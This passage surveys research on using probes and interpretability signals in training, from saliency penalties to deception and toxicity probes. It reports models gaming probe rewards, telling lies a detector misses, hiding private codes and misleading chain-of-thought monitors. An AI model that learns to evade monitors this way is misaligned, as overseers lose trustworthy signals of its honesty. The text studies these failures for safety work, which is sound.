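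*SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) describes draft guidelines from 2023 to 2025 in which the FDA said it expects confirmatory trials to be under way at the time of approval. Starting early helps because patients who can already get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial in which they might be assigned to the comparison group. By Li and Wei's count, 25 of the 31 withdrawals of accelerated approval in cancer have come since 2020, and the FDA has also withdrawn accelerated approval for nine other drugs.

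The requirement can also delay a good drug, particularly for a rare disease, where a company may struggle to find enough patients for even one trial. In October 2026 the FDA announced a new framework for reviewing rare-disease drugs. *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) quotes an analyst who thought the framework might make approvals less of a "guessing game" for investors.

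The 2022 reform applies only to accelerated approvals, but many drugs receive regular approval based on a surrogate. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, from July 2026, reports on a study of two decades of approvals for adult cancers. Most were regular approvals that used surrogate endpoints to extend an existing drug to new uses. Such approvals do not automatically require the company to find out whether patients live longer.

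## Cases where the interpretability signal improved and the model did not

Since at least 2017, researchers have trained neural networks to give more sensible explanations. Some of these experiments measured the outcome separately, so they show whether the network improved along with its explanations.

### Saliency maps and SoLU, 2017 to 2022

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. The simplest kind shows the input gradient, which is how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. If a classifier detects enlarged hearts from X-rays but its map highlights the patient's shoulder, the classifier has probably learned a shortcut, such as relying on a difference between two hospitals' images.

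Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, included the map in the loss. In simplified form,

loss = classification error + λ Σ (A × input gradient)²

where A is 1 for pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square gave away the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 55 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 96 percent for digits without squares. Penalising sensitivity to the squares brought accuracy back to about 96 percent, so the signal and the outcome improved together. But when λ was too large, the network did no better than guessing. A network that ignores the whole image also ignores the irrelevant pixels, so it incurs no penalty.

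Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tried this method and several related ones on chest X-rays. In one task, the classifier had to detect pneumonia after training on data in which 90 percent of the pneumonia cases came from X-rays taken from one direction (front to back or back to front). The test images reversed this pattern. The researchers measured the classifier's performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored each map by its overlap with the region that experts had marked as relevant.

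| Training method | AUC | Overlap with the marked region |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GradMask, which penalises input gradients outside the region | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff, which penalises changes in activations when the rest of the image is scrambled | 0.68 | 0.08 |

In the pneumonia task, GradMask produced the best maps, but its classifier was still no better than chance. ActDiff produced the most accurate classifier, with slightly worse maps than ordinary training. In a second task, detecting enlarged hearts, both methods improved both the maps and accuracy. If each of the study's five methods counts as a trial, the published averages give a trial-level R² of about 0.17 for enlarged hearts and 0.11 for pneumonia, and in the pneumonia task better maps tended to go with lower accuracy. Five methods are too few for a reliable estimate, but these results give no evidence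 that map quality was a good surrogate for accuracy.

All these methods optimised the model, but they probably fell short because they blocked only one route to the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn patterns inside the marked region that also respond to similar features outside it, and that the region itself can contain misleading features. On artificial images, where the shortcut was a separate box, better maps did go with better accuracy.

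Anthropic tried to make language models easier to interpret by changing their design. Many neurons (individual numbers in a layer's activations) respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that models fit in more features by spreading them across many neurons. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) introduced a function, SoLU, that discourages this spreading by letting large values suppress small ones. It turns the values (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), and shrinks a feature spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), to a quarter of its size.

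Evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of neurons with a plausible interpretation from about 35 to 60 percent. The gain was smaller in a 64-layer model, from 33 to 42 percent. By itself, SoLU made models perform like ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. The researchers fixed this by adding a normalisation step that rescales the activations, but this step can restore the spread-out features that SoLU shrank. The evaluators looked at the neurons before this step, where such features are hard to see.

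One researcher informally checked this on one neuron for the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, many more of its weak activations had nothing to do with those words. The researcher knew which activations were which. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, but they later became more pessimistic about their measure, which covered only each neuron's strongest activations. Training never rewarded the models for being interpretable. Elhage and colleagues chose a design that scored well on a measure of one part of the computation, and other parts may have become harder to understand.

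### Choosing a robot's actions by their features

A signal can also fail when developers use it only to choose among a model's outputs. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) tested this with Octo-Base, a robot-control model, in the SimplerEnv simulator. A sparse autoencoder found features in the model's activations that varied with the task and its stage. In a small pilot, features were also associated with success. The researchers used these features as a reward for choosing between candidate action sequences, without training the model.

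The chosen sequences had much higher rewards than randomly chosen ones, but the robot completed its task in only one of four episodes. It did equally badly when the choice was random or based on random features. Octo-Base succeeded in all four episodes when it acted normally, and in three of four with a sampling procedure the researchers had set up by hand.

Four episodes are far too few to estimate a success rate, since one success in four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 81 percent. If two equally good methods were run for four episodes each and had four successes in total, one method would have at least three of them about half the time. The experiment shows that the reward was easy to increase, but it is only weak evidence that increasing it does not help. It is also not evidence that the features themselves did harm, since random choices did just as badly.

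If the result holds up, the most likely reason is that the features accompany success without causing it, like the CD4 count in pregnant women with HIV. A feature might be active whenever the robot has nearly finished, but choosing actions that activate it need not bring the robot closer to finishing. Each choice also changes the robot's next situation, so repeated choices can lead it into situations it would rarely reach otherwise. This makes choosing actions one at a time a harder test than picking the best of several complete answers.

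### A correctness probe as a reward

Even a very accurate probe can be a bad reward. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student report, uses the puzzle Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers, using each once, into an equation that reaches a target. With 97, 11 and 46 and a target of 62, one solution is 97 − 46 + 11. A simple program, the verifier, gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 for anything else.

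The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, with the verifier as the reward. The model's accuracy rose from 29 to 54 percent on a small test. They then fitted a linear probe to predict, from the activation at the end of the model's reasoning, whether its answer would be correct. The probe had an AUC of 0.98 on 406 new problems.

The probe was useful for choosing among finished answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 55 to 67 percent. When the model answered only the half of the problems with the highest probe scores, 98 percent of its answers were correct.

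Yeung and Ramaswamy then replaced the verifier with the probe in the reward. The probe was frozen, but they applied it to a copy of the model that they updated every round, so in effect it read the model being trained. Run A started from the model already trained with the verifier, and run B started from the earlier model.

| Training step | Run A: probe | Run A: verifier | Run B: probe | Run B: verifier |
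|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In both runs, the probe's average score rose almost to 1 while the model got worse at arithmetic. In a later test, the accuracy of the model's first answers had fallen from 55 to 24 percent in run A and from 29 to 7 percent in run B. A developer who checked run A only at step 20 would have seen no harm. The probe detects a desirable property, so it failed by giving false positives rather than false negatives. By the end of run B, it scored almost every wrong answer as correct.

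The model from run B had learned to sound careful. The researchers counted how many of seven kinds of stock wording, such as "step by step" and "the answer is", each response contained. In the model trained only with the verifier, 15 percent of responses contained at least three kinds, and responses with more kinds were more often correct (a correlation of 0.32). In the model from run B, every response contained at least three, and the correlation was only 0.03. One response had to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, but gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. The probe probably treated the style as a sign of correctness, although nobody tested whether removing the stock wording lowered the probe's score. In run A, the model raised the score in a different way, by writing many answers in each response.

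Here the researchers optimised the model, and the probe's score correlated with the outcome but did not cause it. A separate experiment supports this. Before the probe entered the reward, adding its direction to the model's activations affected accuracy no more than adding a random direction. After run A, adding the probe's direction at one strength gave accuracy 8 percentage points higher than adding a random one. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training made the direction partly causal. But with about 97 problems, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, and at twice the strength the difference was −5 points.

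They also tested two ways of using the probe while keeping the verifier in the reward. The first multiplied the probe and verifier scores, so a wrong answer could never earn more than 0.1. First answers were correct 61.1 percent of the time, compared with 58.3 percent with the verifier alone. The second generated eight responses to each problem, kept the four with the highest probe scores and used the verifier to reward those, which gave 59.8 percent. Performance did not collapse under either design, but neither gain was statistically significant in the more cautious analysis, which counted one response per problem.

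The probe still influenced what the model learned. Selecting responses by probe score reduced the average number of answers per response from 1.83 to 0.91, which the researchers describe as the model learning to commit early. But an average of 0.91 means at least 9 percent of responses contained no answer.

A third design uses the probe only as a baseline. Reinforcement learning often compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same problem. The probe could supply that average instead:

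advantage of response i = verifier reward of i − average probe score of the other responses

The baseline doesn't depend on response i, so it affects how noisy the updates are but not their average direction. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for raising the probe's score. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this design but did not compare it with ordinary training, so the case for its safety is theoretical.

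They conclude that a probe is safer the less it influences training, and that these designs matter most for tasks without a verifier. But all three designs need a verifier, so they don't show how to train safely without one. The evidence also comes from one small model, one kind of puzzle and two runs with the probe as the only reward. Probe rewards did reduce false claims in the hallucination training by Prasad and colleagues, so the collapse is not inevitable.

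### Descriptions that pass the reconstruction test

Training can also improve a reader's score without making its claims more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both halves of their natural language autoencoder, the describing model and the reconstructor, to reduce the squared difference between the original activation and its reconstruction, and reported

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

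The reconstruction score is 0 if the reconstructor always produces the average activation, and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on summaries written by Claude, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative in tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, although some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83 to 86 percent on one classification test.

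The share of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a specific chronicle that did not appear in the text. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to check individual claims this way.

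Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined how much the reconstruction depends on each specific claim, using a publicly released autoencoder for the model Qwen-2.5-7B. The audit scored reconstructions by

score = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

where c is the cosine similarity between the original activation and its reconstruction (a measure of whether they point in the same direction), and c₀ is the average similarity for mismatched pairs. A score of 0 is therefore chance and 1 is perfect. The released autoencoder scored 0.84.

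Dingeto then took 1,517 specific claims from the descriptions, replaced each one with a false alternative and reconstructed the activation again. A claim counted as grounded if the change lowered the score by more than a threshold. Only 2.1 percent of claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2 percent at 0.02 and 1.6 percent at 0.10.

These figures are lower bounds because reconstruction is not very sensitive to individual facts. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. But even if the audit missed grounded claims as often as that check missed the topic, the real share of grounded claims would be under 10 percent. An ungrounded claim can still be true, since the describing model can guess correctly.

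A description's score depends mostly on its general meaning, so it can be high whether the details are right or wrong. Paraphrasing the descriptions lowered the score only from 0.84 to 0.75, while hiding their content words lowered it to 0.04. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than general topics, so the activations seem to contain few of the descriptions' details. In this case, people had optimised the reader and left the model unchanged.

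### Private codes

Dingeto found another way to pass the test in small models trained on artificial stories. Each story filled a few slots in a template, such as a name, a place and an object, so the audit could check every claim exactly. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description put her at a market with a mirror, yet its reconstruction score was 0.94. Replacing "market" or "mirror" with another word lowered the score by about 0.1, so the reconstruction depended on these false words.

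Such private codes appeared in all five ordinary training runs. They can develop because training rewards the two halves of the autoencoder only for working together, so any word works if both halves use it the same way. Dingeto tested this with a held-out reader, a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions. With this reader, the share of grounded claims in the coded slots fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true claims remained grounded. The model being described stayed fixed, and the signal improved because the autoencoder's two halves adapted to each other. Fleming and DeMets's four routes do not include this kind of measurement failure.

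It is unclear whether codes like these occur in larger systems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden messages in their autoencoders, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to reconstruction. But these tests might miss a code in which a false word stands for another word, since a paraphrase that still contains "market" could preserve the code. Dingeto found the clearest codes in artificial stories with small vocabularies, and the audit of the released Qwen autoencoder found that it depended on general meaning instead.

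### Fixes that failed

Dingeto tried to make the describing model's claims more grounded, using reinforcement learning and training on the best-scoring descriptions. The clause-by-clause grounding score improved, but a separate audit of individual claims showed no clear change. The describing model had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the score counted. Using another model to pick the most truthful of five descriptions reduced the share of false claims only from 75 to 69 percent.

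Another fix is to train the model being described so that its activations move closer to their reconstructions. In the artificial stories, this removed information from the activations at every training strength tested. Even newly fitted probes could no longer find that information, although the model predicted text as well as before. Activations that contain less information are easier to reconstruct, so training can reduce the reconstruction error by removing the information that people want to read.

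The accuracy of frozen probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps of training the model, even though nobody had trained the model against them. The information was still there, but the model now represented it differently. A linear correction fitted to unlabeled pairs of old and new activations restored the probes' accuracy in all nine cases tested. So if a frozen probe stops detecting something while a model is being trained, the probe may be out of date.

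### Training a model to keep information readable

Dingeto's alternative is RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). It adds small linear predictors, called heads, which learn alongside the model. Each head reads an activation and predicts a chosen fact about the text, such as whether a particular word appeared recently. The model's loss becomes

loss = language-modelling loss + w × prediction error of the heads

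where w sets how much the heads matter. Both the model and the heads are optimised, but toward facts that people can check without a reader. A head gains nothing by reporting that a word is present when it is absent. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiment, by contrast, the reward was highest when the probe gave a favourable score, whether or not the answer was correct.

The heads and the model could still adapt to each other, so Dingeto measured the results with new probes fitted after training. In the artificial stories, these probes recovered all the chosen information. New autoencoders described it correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared in all five runs. RECAP increased the language-modelling loss by only 0.001 nats.

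The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. With 64 chosen words, new probes had an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. RECAP raised the model's loss by an estimated 0.010 nats, which is compatible with no increase. With 512 words, the increase was 0.14 to 0.20 nats. Words that Dingeto had not chosen became no easier to read.

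Descriptions of the activations improved less than the probes did. About 45 percent of the words that a new autoencoder reported were in the text, compared with 6 percent or less without RECAP. The autoencoder still relied on some false words, though somewhat less than before. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap between what probes could find and what the descriptions reported. The probes were therefore more reliable than the descriptions for the chosen words.

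RECAP can also fail in the way it is meant to prevent. An early version with 512 words achieved a low prediction error, and only a test with new, held-out probes revealed that the words had become no easier to read. Most of the words are rare, so the heads achieved this low error by nearly always predicting that a word was absent. Giving more weight to the cases where a word was present fixed the problem.

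The improvement also depends on continued use of the heads during training. When Dingeto trained the RECAP model further without them, most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps. Using them on every tenth step preserved most of it.

RECAP makes information readable without making the model use it. When Dingeto replaced the activations that the heads read, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

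## How the route from signal to weights changes the result

A developer can use the same probe in training by adding its score to the loss and passing the gradient through the probe, by using the probe to help label pairs of responses, or by using its score as a reward. The route determines which changes to the weights improve the score. With a gradient through the probe, training can change the activations behind a response while the wording stays the same. With the other routes, the model usually has to write something different, although the probe may misjudge the new response.

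### Three objectives

A penalty adds the probe's score to the ordinary loss for predicting text:

loss = −log π(x) + λ × p(h(x))

Here π(x) is the probability the model gives to training text x, h(x) is its activations on that text, p is the probe's estimate that an unwanted behaviour is present, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The probe is frozen, but its input comes from the model being trained. The gradient passes back through the probe to the weights that produce h(x), so each step moves the activations in a direction that lowers p.

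In preference training, the probe helps to decide which of two responses is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, π₀ is the model before this training, and σ turns any number into a probability. The probe does not appear in the formula. It affects training only by influencing which response counts as y⁺.

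When the probe supplies a reward by reading a fixed copy of the model, training maximises

average of g(h₀(y)) − β × KL

The model generates a response y, the fixed copy processes it to produce activations h₀(y), and g converts the probe's score into a reward. The KL term is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

The gradient shows why a penalty and a reward differ. If s(y) is the probe's score for a response y that the model wrote, the gradient of the average score has two parts:

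∇E[s] = E[s(y) × ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s(y)]

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to compare training methods. The first part changes how likely the model is to write each response, and the second changes a response's score without changing its words. Standard reinforcement learning uses only the first part, because it treats the reward as a plain number and passes no gradient through the probe.

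| Route | What the probe reads | How its score can improve |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the loss | The model being trained | Activations move, even for the same text |
| Reward from the current model | The model being trained | The model writes different responses, and activations may also drift |
| Reward from a fixed copy | The original model | The model writes different responses |
| Preference labels | Usually the original model | The model learns to favour the kind of response that the probe scored well |

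*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a post reviewing this research, describes the pressure on activations as direct when the gradient passes through the probe and indirect when the probe only affects a reward. Indirect pressure can still teach a model to write responses that get undeserved scores. For example, models trained against programs that read their chain of thought have learned to mislead those programs, even though no gradient passes through the programs.

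### Penalties and preference pairs for toxicity

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both a penalty and preference pairs on Gemma-3-1B, a model with a billion weights and no alignment training. They asked it to respond to toxic comments from online discussions. Each probe was a linear classifier that used the average activation at one layer. They fitted it to 500 of the model's responses, which a separate text classifier had labelled toxic or harmless.

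For preference training, the original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. Wehner and Fritz labeled the response with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected. For comparison, they also built pairs with the text classifier. In the penalty experiment, they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments, which makes a model more toxic, and used the probe to limit the increase.

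They then measured the accuracy of three sets of probes by AUC. The training probes were used in training, the held-out probes were not, and the retrained probes were newly fitted to the trained model.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs from the text classifier | 11% | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Preference pairs from one probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
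| Preference pairs from ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The same with a penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| The same with a penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The original model gave toxic responses to 22 or 23 percent of the test prompts. Preference training with probes therefore reduced toxicity by more than a third, while the penalty prevented only a small part of the increase. A stronger penalty did not help. In a separate set of runs with ten probes, Wehner and Fritz raised λ from 1 to 1,000 and tried three ways of combining the probes. Averaged over the three methods, toxicity was 37 percent at both the weakest and strongest settings.

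The penalty may have had so little effect because the probe scored the model on comments from the dataset. Training could not make those comments less toxic, so it could lower the score only by changing the activations they produced. Meanwhile, the rest of the loss trained the model to predict toxic comments. Preference training, by contrast, made the model more likely to write its own less toxic responses.

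The two experiments therefore differ in their data as well as their route. One trained the model on toxic text and the other on pairs of its own responses, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of the data. The results are also noisy, because each condition had only one training run and 100 test prompts. A fall from 23 to 14 toxic responses in 100 could be chance, and the penalty's apparent benefit is only three responses.

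Wehner and Fritz were surprised that probes stayed more accurate after preference training with probes than after training with the text classifier. They suggest that learning to distinguish responses with high and low probe scores encourages the model to keep the information the probes use. Another possible explanation is that training with the classifier had already removed the clearly toxic responses. The classifier also supplied the labels for measuring probe accuracy, so the few responses it still labeled toxic may have been borderline cases that would be hard for any probe to classify.

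A penalty can also damage a probe without lowering its AUC, which measures only whether toxic responses score higher than harmless ones. Suppose toxic responses score 3, harmless ones score −3, and the probe flags anything above 0. If training lowers every score by 4, the toxic responses score −1 and the probe flags none of them, yet its AUC is still 1. Wehner and Fritz think something like this happened to some extent in their penalty runs, and that lowering the threshold would restore much of the lost accuracy.

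### Gradients through a probe and rewards from a copy

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes a stronger version of that shift. The study took models with no working mechanism for refusing harmful requests and trained them against a harmfulness probe. When the probe stayed frozen, the activations moved across its decision boundary, but the models kept writing mostly harmful text. A linear classifier could still have read harmfulness from the activations, so the information remained even though the probe's old threshold no longer detected it.

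Fel and colleagues compare the routes more directly by training on the same problem with and without a gradient through the probe. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks that allowed reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating instead of doing the task. When gradients passed through the probe, it became substantially less accurate. A newly fitted linear probe could detect the hacking again, so the model's activations still contained information about it. When no gradient passed through the original probe's score, that probe remained largely reliable.

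Reward hacking decreased even when gradients passed through the probe, although this damaged the probe. A developer who looked only at the old probe would have correctly concluded that the behaviour had become rarer, but on unreliable evidence, because that probe could no longer distinguish cheating from honest work very well. In another experiment, on harmful requests, Fel and colleagues found that, among equally useful models, those trained with a reward from a frozen copy were less harmful than those trained against continuously updated probes.

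In these experiments, passing a gradient through a probe affected the probe fairly consistently, but its effect on the model's behaviour varied. The old probe became less reliable, and a new one could recover most of the information. Behaviour improved in the reward-hacking experiment, remained harmful in the harmfulness study and barely changed in the toxicity runs.

### The break-even point for a lie

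A probe that only helps with labelling cannot pull activations across its threshold, but it can make some lies profitable. In the experiment by Cundy and Gleave, an undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the probe catches a lie with probability p, a lie earns on average

p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 3p

This is less than 1, the value of a truthful answer, whenever p is above 1/3. With a probe that catches 57 percent of lies, a lie is worth only 0.29 on average, so even a mediocre probe should be enough to discourage lying. Yet a model trained with such a probe lied in 93 percent of its answers.

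The calculation goes wrong because p is the average detection rate over the lies in the dataset, and a model in training may tell different lies. If the probe catches a particular kind of lie only 10 percent of the time, the expected reward for that kind is 2 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.7, which is higher than the reward for telling the truth. The result depends on the detection rate for the lies that the trained model tells, and training changes which lies those are.

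Reinforcement learning finds such lies by trial and error. Cundy and Gleave used a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has the model write several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose that a group of eight contains six truthful answers, one lie that the probe would catch and one that it would miss. With exact rewards, the group's average is

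(6 × 1 − 1 + 2) / 8 = 0.875

The missed lie scores 1.125 above the average, each truthful answer scores 0.125 above it, and the caught lie scores 1.875 below it. The update discourages the caught lie, but it encourages the missed lie nine times as strongly as each truthful answer. After many such updates, a model that began with mostly truthful answers can end up telling almost only lies that the probe misses.

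Developers might accept this risk because a probe makes expert checking much more efficient. In the experiment, an expert reviews every response that the probe flags. Cundy and Gleave consider a dataset of 120,000 responses, a tenth of them lies, with a budget to check about 18,000. If experts check responses at random, they miss most lies, and the average lie receives a reward of about 1.5, more than the truth does. If a probe selects the same number of responses for checking, experts can catch 80 percent of lies, and the average reward for a lie falls to −0.4. This advantage depends on the model not learning which lies the probe misses.

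### What decided between honesty and deception

The experiment used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The probe was frozen, read the original model, and was used only to influence the labels. Cundy and Gleave changed its true positive rate by moving its threshold. A more sensitive threshold catches more lies but also flags more truthful answers. With DPO, they trained the model directly on the labelled pairs. With GRPO, they first trained a reward model to predict the labels and used its scores as the reward.

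| Model | Probe's true positive rate during labelling | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 22% |
| Trained with GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| Trained with GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| Trained with DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, the result changed abruptly with the share of lies the probe caught. Models were mostly honest when it caught more than about 90 percent, but had deception rates above 85 percent when it caught fewer than about 70 percent. The reward model may partly explain this. It always recognised truthful answers, but it had to learn from examples which lies the probe would miss, and an accurate probe leaves few such examples. Of 58,500 deceptive responses, a probe that catches 90 percent misses 5,850, while one that catches 57 percent misses about 25,000.

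A better reward model made the deception problem worse. When Cundy and Gleave trained one to predict the exact reward for each response, deception took over at a higher probe true positive rate, around 75 percent instead of 60 percent by their comparison. Lowering that rate from 88 to 70 percent raised the share of undetected lies that the new reward model recognised from 35 to 55 percent, but raised the deception rate from about 25 to 90 percent. They doubt that the change in the reward model alone explains such a large jump. Reinforcement learning may contribute by compounding small advantages, because lies that earn a reward become more common and then earn it more often.

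DPO never produced such a jump. The deception rate rose gradually as the probe became less sensitive and stayed under 25 percent at realistic true positive rates. Because the model gets no feedback on its own responses under DPO, it has little opportunity to discover which lies the probe misses. It can still learn how often labellers preferred lies in general. Under the formula for converting rewards into choices, that share is

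share of pairs in which the lie wins ≈ 0.73 − 0.61p

which is 24 percent for a probe that catches 80 percent of lies. (The paper gives 5 percent as the chance that a labeller picks a detected lie, but its formula and rewards give 12 percent, the figure used here.) The DPO models followed this kind of gradual trend much more closely than the GRPO models did.

A deception rate under 25 percent also doesn't by itself show that training made the model more honest, because the original model already deceived in 22 percent of its answers. Some of those answers were to prompts in which outside attackers had compromised the assistant and were forcing it to lie. DPO mostly didn't make the model more deceptive than it had been, but only some runs made it clearly more honest.

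The penalty for drifting from the original model mattered when the probe was mediocre. In theory, a fully optimised model writes each response with probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where R is the reward. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, so full optimisation multiplies the odds of telling it instead of the truth by e^(1/β). With β = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. Real training stops well short of this, and the reward model makes mistakes, but the formula explains why β can have such a large effect. With a probe that caught about 70 percent of lies, deception fell towards zero as β increased. Below β = 0.05, about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies, and at the lowest values the model gave nearly every answer in the same stilted template.

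With a probe that caught about 90 percent of lies, changing β made much less difference, and under DPO it made almost none. The protection also depends on the reference model, because the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to it. The reference model in this experiment was mostly honest. If it had lied often, the same penalty would have helped preserve the lying. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports similar results from Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained four models to write code in a setting that rewarded cheating. Stronger KL and probe penalties made training substantially more likely to produce an honest model, without reducing how often the models' code passed the tests.

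False alarms can matter too. In a cheaper version of the labelling scheme, no expert reviewed the flagged responses, and every one got −1 even if it was true. If the probe wrongly flags a share f of truthful answers, the truth earns 1 − 2f on average, and the break-even detection rate rises from 1/3 to

p = (1 + 2f)/3

Even at a false positive rate of 10 percent, this is only 40 percent, so the average incentive still favours honesty. But in early tests, deception increased again when the true positive rate rose above 90 percent, where false positives become common. Cundy and Gleave suggest that punishing truthful answers gives the reward model more information about the probe. Making a probe more sensitive can therefore increase deception if the developer trusts the probe without review.

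Across these training runs, the probe's results were a poor guide to the model's honesty. At the threshold used in labelling, the probe flagged very few final answers from either the honest or the deceptive GRPO models. Many of the deceptive model's lies scored below that threshold but well above typical truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also produced more false alarms. The DPO model was mostly honest but also had raised scores, so the same change would have flagged many truthful answers.

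The study used one dataset and at least two random seeds per setting. Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights showed no clear trend with size, though all three rarely lied when the probe caught more than 90 percent of lies. Larger models could make the problem easier, since the probe's AUC rose from 0.981 on the smallest model to 0.995 on one with 70 billion weights, or harder, since a larger reward model might need fewer examples to learn what the probe misses.

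### Probe rewards for fewer hallucinations

Prasad and colleagues used probes more directly, as part of the reward. Their reward probes read a fixed copy of Gemma 3 and scored the model's attempts to correct or retract claims that other probes had flagged. Training ran for 360 steps.

The reward combined the probe's score with the original Gemma model's judgment of whether each attempt was readable and specific. An unreadable attempt earned −0.2 and a vague one earned 0, whatever the probe's score. A good correction could earn at most 0.95 and a retraction at most 0.65, so that the model would not retract everything. These limits also meant that the model gained nothing by pushing the probe's score to an extreme.

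The headline result, a 58 percent reduction in hallucinations, combines the effects of training with those of running the probes while the model writes. Averaging the three runs in the paper's tables gives the number of false claims per answer at each stage:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
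| With corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the claims it repaired | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest gain, 35 points, is in the text that follows a correction. After correcting an early mistake, a model makes fewer claims that build on it and may become more careful in general.

Much of this reduction is possible without any training. The original model had 31 percent fewer hallucinations when the same probes flagged its claims and its own corrections were inserted. The trained model, used in the same way with one attempt at each correction, had 57 percent fewer, and choosing the best of 32 attempts added about one point. Training therefore accounted for 10 points of the reduction without the probes running and about 26 points with them. The larger figure partly reflects a skill that the reward taught directly, which is correcting or retracting false claims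 that the probes caught. The model did this successfully for 17 percent of those claims before training and 52 percent afterwards.

The 10-point figure is the best evidence that training on the signal improved the model more generally. The reward applied only to how the model handled flagged claims, but its original answers also became modestly more accurate, with false claims per answer falling from 17.5 to 15.8.

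### Side effects and the condition of the probes

The trained model made fewer false claims while making about as many claims overall, so the improvement did not come from saying less, which would have made its answers less useful. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. When corrections were inserted as it wrote, the number fell to about 59, too small a drop to explain the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 1,000 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them and preferred the trained model's 50.9 percent of the time. Scores on ten standard tests were mostly within a point of the original model's, but MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2 percent.

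Two problems did appear. In about 3 percent of answers with inserted corrections, a mistaken correction near the start derailed the rest of the answer. In one answer about a real court case, the model said it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and repeatedly withdrew what it had just written.

The probes also wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. Before training, the model stood by 29 to 44 percent of these claims, depending on the run, but after training it almost never did, probably because keeping a claim always received a reward of 0 while changing it could receive much more. The 13-point figure is net of the errors this introduced. A developer who wanted the model to resist false alarms would have to reward it for doing so.

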